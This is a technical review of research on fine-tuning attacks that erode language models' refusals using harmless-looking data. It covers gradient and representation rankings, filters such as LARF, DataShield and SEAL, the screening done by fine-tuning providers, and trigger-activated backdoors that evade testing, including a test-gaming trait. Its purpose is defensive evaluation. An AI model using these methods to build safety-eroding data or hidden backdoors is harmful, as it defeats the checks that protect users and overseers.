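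In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) alternate training between a customer's data and alignment data, meaning examples of safe behavior. They found that training became unstable, and the model less safe, when too few steps used the alignment data, so they added a proximal term, a penalty that limits how far the weights can drift in each phase. On four tasks, this made the model safer while keeping its accuracy. They designed Lisa for customer data mixed with harmful examples, so harmless but damaging examples are a somewhat different test.

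When Guan and colleagues used BeaverTails as Lisa's alignment data, Lisa did not reliably prevent the damage at any balance between the two phases. They then switched to a version of BeaverTails with refusals as answers. Harmfulness was 1.52 with two steps on alignment data for every 18 on customer data, 1.17 with equal numbers of steps (about the same as before fine-tuning), and 1.01 with 18 alignment steps for every two on customer data. These figures, which appear in an appendix, contradict the broad claim in the abstract.

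These results don't show that Lisa solves the problem, because Guan and colleagues report neither usefulness nor over-refusal for these runs. Some of the low scores could come from refusing too much. That risk is highest in the run with the best score, where only a tenth of the steps used the customer's data. The result at two alignment steps in 20 is more informative, because that model had much more opportunity to learn the customer's task and still scored far below 3.5.

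The data preparation removed refusals as well as harmful text from Alpaca and Dolly, which may also have made fine-tuning look more dangerous. This probably matters little for the 100 selected examples. But a customer who downloads Dolly gets the refusals too, and if five refusals can lower harmfulness, the original datasets may be safer than the versions in the experiment.

The paper's evidence supports the claim that filters for harmful content don't stop this attack, but that training on refusals reduces its effect a good deal. The abstract's claim is broader. How many refusals a model needs, and whether they should match the style of the customer's data, are separate questions.

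### What fine-tuning services screen for now

Large providers check both the training data and the finished model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described both checks on its Azure cloud service in 2025. Microsoft first screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if the screening finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful in the same four categories. The categories leave out malware and fraud, which HEx-PHI covers, although a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests in general would probably still fail the check for violence.

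OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. It also screens training files, apparently with something other than its public moderation tool. In the 2025 forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file for too many policy violations, although the public tool had flagged none of the examples. This is one person's account, but if it is right, experiments with the public tool can't show exactly what OpenAI would reject. On Amazon's Bedrock service, automated tests flag fine-tuning jobs with material that may conflict with Anthropic's license terms, and AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* advises customers to look for content that breaks Anthropic's usage policies.

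Testing the finished model is the more promising check against harmless but damaging data, because it can detect lost refusals whatever caused them. It is hard to know how well this works in practice, because Guan and colleagues fine-tuned only open models and the providers' documentation does not give the thresholds. Zhao and colleagues could use their fine-tuned GPT-4o, so OpenAI's checks at the time did not block it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) adds that a model can behave well in every test and become dangerous only when a prompt contains a trigger known to the attacker. A test of plain requests could also miss a model that refuses them but complies when someone asks for a numbered list.

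OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which many of these experiments used. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones on January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down with their base models on January 14, 2027. Customers who switch to training open models on their own hardware will have to screen their data and test the resulting models themselves.

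## Ranking harmless examples by similarity to harmful ones

A fine-tuning service could screen an example by passing it through the model and comparing the result with what known harmful examples produce, whereas a moderation filter judges the example's text. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) introduced this kind of screening in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. To find which harmless examples weaken a model's safety, they ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by similarity to harmful data, fine-tuned models on the top 100 and measured how many harmful requests the models then answered.

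The comparison needs anchors, a small set of examples already known to be harmful or safe. The harmful anchors were ten requests about illegal activities with harmful answers, drawn from 100 such pairs used by Qi and colleagues. The safe anchors were the same ten requests with refusals or other safe responses from a model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Representation matching

He and colleagues represent an example *z* by a vector *h*(*z*), the model's last hidden state at the final token of the answer. The model can draw on all the earlier tokens when it computes this state, so one vector can reflect both the request and the answer. They compare two examples using cosine similarity,

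$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each harmful anchor, they select the harmless examples with the highest similarity.

This takes little compute, since the model only has to process each example once. But it relies on the assumption that examples with similar representations also change the weights in similar ways, which isn't always true.

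### Gradient matching

Gradient matching estimates the change in the weights directly. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is the negative log-probability of the answer in example *z*, the same quantity that fine-tuning minimizes. Its gradient, *g*(*z*), gives the rate at which the loss would rise with each weight. One training step on *z* moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

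$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(z).$$

Now take a second example *z′*, such as a harmful request with a harmful answer. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss on *z′* by extending a straight line from the old one:

$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + g(z')\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

Substituting the training step for θ′ − θ gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle g(z), g(z')\rangle.$$

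The left side is how much training on *z* lowers the loss on *z′*. If the inner product on the right is positive, training on the harmless example makes the harmful answer more likely, whatever the harmless example is about.

The method is a simplified version of LESS, which Xia and colleagues developed to select useful training data. Raw gradients favored short examples, so He and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same magnitude. They computed the loss on only the first ten tokens of each answer, because those tokens usually show whether the model is refusing. They also averaged the gradients within each anchor set, so each candidate needs only one comparison per set.

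### The two-anchor score

He and colleagues score each candidate by its similarity to the harmful anchors minus its similarity to the safe ones:

$$S(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

They added the safe anchors because gradients are noisy and because lowering the loss on harmful answers is not quite the same as making a model comply more often. The Taylor argument helps explain the second reason. Whether a model complies depends on how likely the harmful answer is compared with a refusal, and *S*(*z*) estimates how training on *z* changes this relative likelihood.

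For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and the average gradient is (0.6, 0.8) for the harmful answers and (−0.6, 0.8) for the refusals. The second number is the same because both respond to the same requests.

| Candidate | Gradient | Similarity to harmful | Similarity to safe | Two-anchor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | −1.00 | 0.72 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
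| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 1.00 | −0.72 |

Similarity to harmful answers alone ranks B as the most dangerous example and A as the least, while the two-anchor score ranks A first. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step on A raises the loss on harmful answers by 0.028 and on refusals by 0.1. Both become less likely, but refusals drop by a larger factor, so the odds of a harmful answer over a refusal rise by about 7%. Training on B leaves those odds unchanged.

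### Results for 100 selected examples

He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each set and tested it on the 520 requests in AdvBench. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that received a 5. The original model had an ASR of 0%, and fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%. The figures below are averages of five runs.

| Training data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
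|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 by representation matching | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 by gradient matching, two anchors | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

On Alpaca, both methods found harmless examples that did about as much damage as harmful ones. The examples chosen by representation matching did slightly more damage than the harmful data according to the GPT-3.5 judge, but slightly less (94.6% against 95.3%) when He and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase. On Dolly, gradient matching did better on average, although its results had a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

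The selected examples also weakened the safety of other models. Llama-3-8B had an ASR of 57.0% after training on the Alpaca examples that representation matching had selected with Llama 2, compared with 25.9% for random examples. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%. These gaps are smaller than the one for Llama 2, which suggests that some of the danger is specific to the model used for the ranking.

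The ASR depends heavily on which harmful anchors are used and how many. With ten hate-speech examples as anchors, the top 100 examples gave an ASR of 40.2%, compared with 66.5% for illegal activities. In a separate test, cutting the number of anchors from ten to five reduced the ASR of the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%, not far above random selection. Ten anchors can be enough, but a provider would need to check that the ten it chose work.

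### Lists, bullet points and mathematics

All the top Alpaca examples from representation matching were lists or bullet points, such as five ways to stay motivated. Gradient matching selected more varied examples. With the illegal-activities anchors, 45 of its top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list, and about half of its top Dolly examples had answers that began like a list. With the hate-speech anchors, 32 of its top 100 Alpaca examples were mathematics or unit conversions.

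He et al. then tested these formats without using either ranking. They used keywords to pick 100 list requests and 100 mathematics questions from Alpaca. In a separate test, they rewrote the answers to 100 random examples as lists.

| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| List requests | 39.4% |
| Mathematics | 56.3% |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

The rewriting test is the most informative because it changes the format while keeping the questions the same. Its result is consistent with the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained models on harmless numbered lists. The keyword-selected lists did less damage than the top-ranked examples, so the rankings probably reflect something besides format.

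The effect of math examples is harder to explain by formatting, since many of the answers are just a number. Like other very short answers, these may do damage by training the model to begin with the solution.

A ranking might let a customer keep the useful part of a dataset and drop the dangerous part. He and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they could also measure accuracy. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples ranked highest by gradient matching gave an ASR of 53.4%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 ranked lowest. They describe the resulting models as similarly useful, but accuracy rose from 18.4% to 21.0% with the top examples and only to 19.2% with the bottom ones. With 500 test questions, neither gain is clearly different from zero, so this experiment can't show that the safer examples still teach mathematics.

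On GSM8K, training on the 100 examples that representation matching ranked highest gave a lower attack success rate (18.3%) than training on the 100 it ranked lowest (47.3%), the opposite of what the ranking is meant to achieve. He et al. attribute this to the weak link between what a model represents and how training changes it. A provider that had tested representation matching only on Alpaca would have missed this failure.

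### Why the lowest-ranked examples were also dangerous

If similarity to harmful data measured danger, the lowest-ranked examples would be the safest. He et al. tested this for gradient matching, with and without the safe anchors.

| Dataset | Anchors | ASR, top 100 | ASR, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
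| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With only harmful anchors, the least similar Alpaca examples damaged the model's safety about as much as the most similar ones. On Dolly, the least similar examples made the model answer almost half of the harmful requests, while the most similar ones left it about as safe as random examples did.

He and colleagues suspect that similarity to harmful data misses some confounding factor. Candidate A in the invented example suggests that this factor could be what a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request have in common, including the topic and the language. Because of these shared features, their gradients probably overlap. An example whose gradient opposes this common part will look very different from harmful data, but it may weaken refusals even more than it weakens harmful answers. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers cancels the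 common part. Comparing the two similarities for Dolly's bottom 100 would show whether this happened.

Similarity to harmful data is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself. The useful measure is how much closer an example is to examples of compliance than to examples of refusal, which requires having both kinds.

Adding safe anchors didn't fully solve the problem. Fine-tuning on the bottom 100 Dolly examples still gave an ASR of 17.5%, about twice that of random examples. Results varied enough between runs that this could have been chance, but a later replication makes that less likely. *DataShield* applied the two-anchor score to three newer models, fine-tuned each on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples, and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. In all nine comparisons, the lowest-ranked examples were safer than random ones when drawn from Alpaca but more dangerous when drawn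 from Dolly. On HarmBench, one of the three test sets, Llama 3 had an ASR of 43.0% after training on the bottom examples, 20.0% after random ones and 85.0% after the top ones.

The score separates very dangerous examples from less dangerous ones, but a low score doesn't mean an example is safe. A customer who kept only the lowest-ranked part of Dolly would have done better to choose examples at random. The score also made little difference when *Follow the Gradient* used it to filter a much larger dataset.

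Both ends of a ranking might be dangerous because each contains examples that resemble one another. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested this idea without harmful anchors. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of examples with similar representations and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of lists. The model gave harmful answers to 56.33% of test requests, compared with 40.67% after training on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. With Dolly, the rates were 68.67% for a cluster of similar examples and 52.33% for the examples most similar to harmful data.

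They conclude that uniform data make a model adapt too narrowly and stop refusing harmful requests. But the Alpaca cluster consisted of lists, so the list format could also explain its effect. Uniformity also can't be enough on its own, because the equally uniform poems in Zhao and colleagues' experiment did little damage.

### What a first-order estimate leaves out

The Taylor expansion describes one small step from the original weights. Fine-tuning on 100 examples for five epochs in batches of 20 takes 25 steps, and the gradients change after each one. The expansion also treats each example separately, while fine-tuning averages the gradients in a batch. Consistent with this, the top-ranked GSM8K examples did much less damage in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20.

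Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that these later changes can be decisive. An example's gradient may start at right angles to the directions in weight space that matter for safety, so a first-order score would be close to zero. But as the weights move, the curvature of the training loss can turn later updates toward those directions. They prove that, early in training and under certain conditions, the resulting decline in safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the training time would make the decline 16 times larger.

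The proof assumes that the model starts out optimal at every safety skill, which no real model is. First-order scores do carry some information, since He and colleagues used them to find such damaging examples. But the similarities they measured were tiny. The average cosine with the harmful gradients was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. The size of the cosine is also a poor predictor of harm. The average for lists was five times that for GSM8K, yet random samples of the two did about equal damage (39.4% and 41.0%).

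Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) challenge such rankings more directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that random examples weakened refusal about as much as those at the top and bottom of a gradient ranking. The attack success rate (ASR) reached as high as 85.7% after training on only 100 harmless examples. They conclude that a conflict between an example's gradient and safety is sufficient but not necessary to weaken refusal.

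He and colleagues may have got such different results from Guo and colleagues because they started with a different model. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had been through Meta's extensive safety training and kept most of its refusals after fine-tuning on random examples. Guo and colleagues' main analysis used a model that had learned to refuse from a dataset called Align-10k, and its refusals may have been easier to remove. If so, ranking is useful for a model that keeps its refusals after fine-tuning on most harmless data, but of little use for one that almost any data will damage.

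### Similarity to the model's original safety data

Hsiung and colleagues also compared fine-tuning data with the examples from which a model first learned to refuse. They suspected that refusals would be less durable if those examples resembled the later fine-tuning data. Meta's safety data aren't public, so the researchers trained their own chat models from Llama 2's base versions, using general conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses.

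For each later fine-tuning task, the researchers selected 1,000 or 5,000 of these safety examples, taking either the most similar to the task data, the least similar, or a random sample. They measured similarity as in representation matching, but computed the vectors with a model that had no safety training. They then safety-trained models on the selected examples, fine-tuned them on the task, and measured the share of harmful answers to requests from HEx-PHI.

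They report that the least similar safety data lowered this share by up to 10.33 percentage points compared with the most similar. The difference was this large for the 13-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuned on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. It gave harmful answers 80.33% of the time with the most similar data and 70.00% with the least similar, so even the better version had lost most of its refusals. Some of the difference may have existed before fine-tuning. Averaged over the study's four tasks, models of that size began at 16.67% with the most similar safety data and 10.33% with the least similar.

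The other results moderately support the idea. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* describes the advantage of dissimilar data as consistent, but when the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples was trained on openly harmful data, the least similar set gave the worst result, 69.67% against 67.00% for the most similar. On Alpaca, the least similar set was best in all four comparisons without an added defense, but the random set was worst in three of them. If similarity alone determined how durable refusals are, the random set should have come between the other two.

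These findings can be consistent with the two-anchor score, which treats similarity to safe answers as a good sign, because the two studies address different questions. He and colleagues ask whether a new example pushes a finished model toward refusing. Hsiung and colleagues change the data from which the model learned to refuse and measure how well those refusals survive. A new example could support refusal in one model even if refusals learned from similar data are generally easier to overwrite.

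Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider keep several safety-trained models and fine-tune the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's file. They also recommend keeping safety data private, because an attacker could use them to design a more damaging fine-tuning set. But their results don't support discarding safety examples merely because they resemble a customer's task. Without an added defense, models trained on all 7,774 safety examples gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca or SAMSum than models trained on the 5,000 least similar ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on SAMSum, 53.33% of answers were harmful with the full set and 70.00% with the least similar subset. This 16.67-point difference is larger than the 10.33-point gain from choosing dissimilar data.

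## Removing the flagged examples before training

Most tests of a ranking train a model on the flagged examples alone. If the model stops refusing, those examples can do harm, but deleting them from a larger dataset may not protect the model, because the remaining examples may do similar damage. A direct test deletes the flagged examples, trains on the rest, and compares the result with that of deleting the same number at random. It also checks whether the model still learns the customer's task.

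Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on their method, LARF, in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*. The method looked much more useful in one kind of test than in the other.

### How LARF scores an example

A chat model processes text through a stack of layers, and LARF first looks for the layer that affects refusal most. The researchers generated 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as requests for ways to "kill time", which a cautious model sometimes refuses. They strengthened one layer by multiplying its weights by 1.1 and counted the refusals, then weakened it by multiplying them by 0.9 and counted again. They repeated this with 1.2 and 0.8, and for every layer from the 11th up. The sensitivity of layer *l* is

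$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

where *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ are the numbers of refusals with the layer strengthened and weakened by a fraction α. Layer 13 was the most sensitive in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model. Llama 3's maximum of 370 means that changing this one layer shifted the count by 37 refusals at 10% or 74 at 20%.

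LARF then takes the representation *r*(*z*) of each training example at that layer and compares it with two averages. Both averages come from the same 100 harmful requests, paired with harmful answers in one case and refusals in the other:

$$\text{score}(z) = \cos(r(z), \bar r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r(z), \bar r_{\text{safe}}).$$

This method computes the two-anchor score from representations instead of gradients, which takes much less compute. Ranking Alpaca took half an hour on one GPU, while computing the gradients took three hours on four GPUs. Leaving out the safe average made the ranking worse at both the top and the bottom, as He and colleagues had found for gradients.

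### Training on the worst examples and deleting them

Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%. Training on 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5%, which means that much of the increase didn't depend on the ranking. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 0%.

Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets: Magicoder (programming), PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research) and MetaMath (mathematics). They deleted the 2,000 examples with the highest LARF scores from each set and trained on the other 8,000. As a control, they deleted 2,000 at random and averaged three runs. They measured safety on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation.

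| Model and task | ASR, random removal | ASR, LARF removal | Task score, random removal | Task score, LARF removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 28.00% | 22.00% | 53.05 | 53.05 |
| Llama 3, medicine | 29.25% | 28.75% | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 18.75% | 18.00% | 21.22 | 21.34 |
| Llama 3.1, code | 14.50% | 10.25% | 62.50 | 62.80 |
| Llama 3.1, medicine | 11.00% | 10.25% | 76.5 | 76.8 |
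| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 14.50% | 14.50% | 28.36 | 29.02 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 37.50% | 31.50% | 71.95 | 72.56 |
| Qwen2.5, medicine | 25.75% | 20.50% | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5, mathematics | 26.25% | 25.50% | 36.77 | 36.74 |

LARF removal gave a lower ASR than random removal in eight of the nine rows and the same ASR in the other. That consistency suggests a real effect, but the average difference is only 2.7 percentage points. The half-point difference for Llama 3 on medicine is two requests out of 400. Even the larger differences aren't convincing individually, given how much the random seed can change such results. Code is the only task on which all three models improved by more than four points.

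The task scores differ by less than one point, so removing the examples LARF chose hurt performance no more than removing random ones. The control also lost 2,000 examples, so this comparison can't show whether deleting that many lowers the scores. The experiment has no model trained on all 10,000 examples, which would have shown both the effect of deletion on task scores and how much damage there was for the filtering to prevent.

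There may not have been much. The researchers used LoRA on all the linear layers when training on the worst Alpaca examples, but on only two of the weight matrices in each layer in the removal test. They also changed the judge from Llama Guard to GPT-4o and counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, so the 39% can't safely be compared with the figures in the table.

The task datasets also contained fewer of the examples that LARF flags. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that scored highest on Llama 3.1, 872 had answers formatted as lists, compared with 276 in an average 1,000. The average per 1,000 was 259 in the code dataset, seven in mathematics and one or two in medicine. If LARF mainly finds damaging lists, it had little to delete from the mathematics and medical datasets. This fits the results for the two Llama models but not for Qwen2.5, which improved by more than five points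 on the medical data.

The same pattern held for larger models trained on PubMedQA, though only one of the reductions would matter much to a provider. Removing the examples that LARF flagged lowered the ASR from 26.25% to 20.25% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but only from 56.50% to 55.75% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 36.50% to 36.00% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

### DataShield's compliance score

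*DataShield* (June 2026) scores an example by how far its answer would push the model toward complying. The researchers began with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each response, then subtracted the mean for refusals from the mean for harmful answers to get a compliance direction, *v*.

DataShield computes this direction at every layer and uses the layer where it best separates the two kinds of answer. It measures separation as the share of the variation along *v* that lies between the two groups rather than within them. It chose layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. Each is one layer above LARF's choice, or possibly the same layer if the studies number layers differently. The two methods therefore almost agree on the layer, although LARF changes the model's weights and DataShield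 only reads its activations.

The compliance shift score for a training prompt *x* is

$$\text{CSS}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v,$$

where *y′* is the answer in the training data, *y* is the model's own answer to the same prompt, *h* is the average activation over an answer, and *v* has length 1. The score is high if the training answer lies further in the compliance direction than what the model would have written anyway. LARF has no such baseline and would give an example the same score whatever the model's own answer was.

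Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the activation at the prompt's last token in place of *h*(*y*). To check this shortcut, the researchers compared average scores with GPT-4's ratings of compliance across several datasets and found correlations above 0.9. But they compared whole groups of answers, some of them stock acceptances or refusals, so the result is weak evidence that the shortcut correctly ranks two ordinary Alpaca examples.

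In the removal test, the researchers took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, deleted the 2,000 highest-scoring ones and trained on the rest. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, as judged by Llama Guard.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | No filter | LARF removal | DataShield removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
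| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 52.25% | 51.25% |

Both filters helped much more here than LARF did on the three task datasets. DataShield did better than LARF in all 18 comparisons across three sets of harmful requests, although its lead on DirectHarm4 ranged from 0.75 to 8 points. Neither filter fully restored the original level of safety, though Llama 3 on Alpaca came close. DataShield prevented 58% of the rise in ASR for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca but only 29% for Llama 3 on Dolly, where the model still answered 60% of harmful requests.

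The experiment has no random-removal control, so some of the improvement could come from training on 8,000 examples instead of 10,000. It also includes no measure of task performance, which the deletions could hurt. DataShield deletes the highest-scoring examples, which in Dolly were often brainstorming tasks and open questions with long answers, while the lowest-scoring ones were more often classification or information extraction. A customer who wants a model for brainstorming could lose the most relevant part of the dataset.

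Some of the baseline figures also look wrong. The unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly match those for a gradient filter on Llama 3 to the last digit on all three test sets, so at least one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake. This doesn't affect the comparison between DataShield and LARF, but it makes the benefit of filtering in the last row of the table uncertain.

### SEAL, a trained ranker

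*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns the ranking instead of computing it from a fixed formula. It gives every training example an adjustable weight and looks for weights such that a model trained on the weighted data also fits a separate set of safe examples. It then discards the examples with the lowest weights. This takes far more compute than LARF. In the *DataShield* comparison, SEAL took 40 hours on two GPUs for 10,000 examples, while LARF took ten minutes on one.

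In Shen and colleagues' experiments, SEAL was good at finding harmful content, but when the data were harmless it had no advantage over random removal on harmful requests. They first tested it on a dataset with about 22,000 potentially unsafe examples mixed in and removed 20% of the data. GPT-4 compared the resulting Llama 3 model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model trained on the full dataset. It preferred the SEAL model's answers 69% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained after random removal. On a harmless dataset with 10% removed, the figures for Llama 2 were 52.6% for SEAL and 53.5% for random removal.

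In the later *DataShield* experiment, removing the examples SEAL flagged reduced the ASR, but in all 18 cases it did so by less than removing those LARF flagged. Another later comparison, by Li and colleagues, reports identical results for every model and test set whether training used the 1,000 examples SEAL ranks as most dangerous or the 1,000 it ranks as safest. These results are very unlikely to be correct, so they can't show how well SEAL separates dangerous examples from safe ones.

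### A removal test on nearly a million examples

The largest removal test, in *Follow the Gradient*, does have a random control. It used Tulu 3, a mixture of 939,343 examples including conversations, mathematics, code and safety data. The researchers computed a compressed gradient for each example, using only the last four blocks of layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. They deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, trained four models on the rest, and attacked each with GCG, optimizing a new suffix for every harmful request. The figures are average ASRs over three runs, with standard errors of at most 2.6 points.

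| Model | All data | Random removal | Two-anchor removal | Removal by similarity to unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

This result is the best evidence that deleting selected examples protects a model, because random removal brought no consistent benefit. It also connects the two routes to harm, since changing the training data made the models more resistant to suffixes in the prompt. Compared with training on all the data, removing the flagged examples also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful topic gradually over several turns, by three to seven points. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, code and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained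 on the full dataset, and over-refusal didn't rise consistently.

However, the gain is modest. The "up to 22%" in the paper's abstract is a relative reduction, from 47.7% to 37.0%, and against three of the four models, at least 30% of the attacks still succeeded.

It is also unclear why this filter worked better than the two-anchor score. Similarity to harmful answers alone worked poorly in He and colleagues' experiments, and here the filter deleted about 40% of the examples from two safety datasets, including some refusals, probably because their gradients overlap with those of harmful answers. The filter could have done better because it used whole answers, rather than only the first ten tokens as the two-anchor score does, or because it compared each example with clusters of unsafe answers instead of one average.

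Tulu 3 isn't as plainly harmless as Alpaca, so the researchers tested whether the filter had simply caught unsafe content. They had a language model rate every example for safety, then deleted the worst-rated 20%. This changed the ASR of the three smaller models by no more than two points, so openly unsafe text doesn't seem to be the main cause.

### When the whole dataset carries the feature

The provider ranks the examples in a dataset against each other and deletes a fixed share from the top. This works best if a few examples cause most of the damage. In Zhao and colleagues' Structure dataset, all 1,000 answers are numbered lists, so removing the list format would mean deleting the whole dataset. Deleting the top 20% would leave 800 lists, and 100 were enough to do serious damage in He and colleagues' rewriting test.

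This is a prediction, since none of these removal tests used such a uniform dataset, but the Dolly results are consistent with it. Removing a fixed share of a safe dataset has the opposite problem, because it deletes useful examples for no benefit. An absolute threshold could avoid that, but these studies test only rankings, and a cutoff chosen for one model and layer might not suit another.

Removal also depends on whether the middle of the ranking is accurate, which can't be measured by testing only the top and bottom 1,000 examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained models on five groups of 1,000 examples, spaced from the top of each ranking to the bottom. With LARF's ranking of Dolly, the top group gave Qwen3-8B an attack success rate of 84.2% and the next group gave 70.9%, so deleting only the top group would leave plenty of damaging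 data. On Llama 2, LARF's top group gave 1.3% and its middle group 15.8%, so a filter that deleted the top group would have removed the wrong examples. Across three models and two datasets, LARF never put all five groups in the right order, and the two-anchor score did so once.

Wang and colleagues propose their own score, which estimates how much more one training step on an example moves the model's weights toward those of a model trained on harmful data than toward those of a model given extra safety training. The score put the groups in the right order in 10 of 12 settings. However, it depends on the weights from which that step starts. In three settings the researchers didn't use their usual first choice of starting weights because, they say, it didn't predict the damage consistently. The score may therefore do less well on a new dataset. They also didn't test whether deleting the flagged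 examples protects a model.

Their results on dataset size suggest another limit to removing flagged examples. As the number of Alpaca examples rose from 3,000 to 50,000, an automatic safety rating of Qwen3-8B's answers fell from 3.8 to −0.3, where higher is safer. More examples also meant more training steps, so dataset size and training length may both have contributed. If many ordinary examples each weaken refusal a little, deleting the worst ones leaves most of the small effects in place.

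### When examples interact

Adding up per-example scores assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the dataset. This assumption fails for near-duplicates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-identical examples can each look influential, but adding both has roughly the effect of adding one. Deleting one of them therefore achieves little. Similarly, if a filter deletes the most suspicious of a thousand numbered lists, the remaining lists may still teach the format.

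Examples that look harmless can also become dangerous when combined with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data of the same kind. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger.

In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained that name, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists didn't have this effect, so the ordinary lists must have caused it.

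Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the hidden trait. Training links the trait mainly to the task, and the trait doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better predictor. Unrelated clean data provides less of this contrast, and in most of the experiments it had little or no effect.

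The same thing happened, more weakly, with a harmful trait. Training a model on examples of gaming tests, all with the same unusual system prompt, hardly changed its answers to other questions. Adding contrasting clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under that system prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the share under a normal prompt stayed low. A provider that tested the suspicious examples alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

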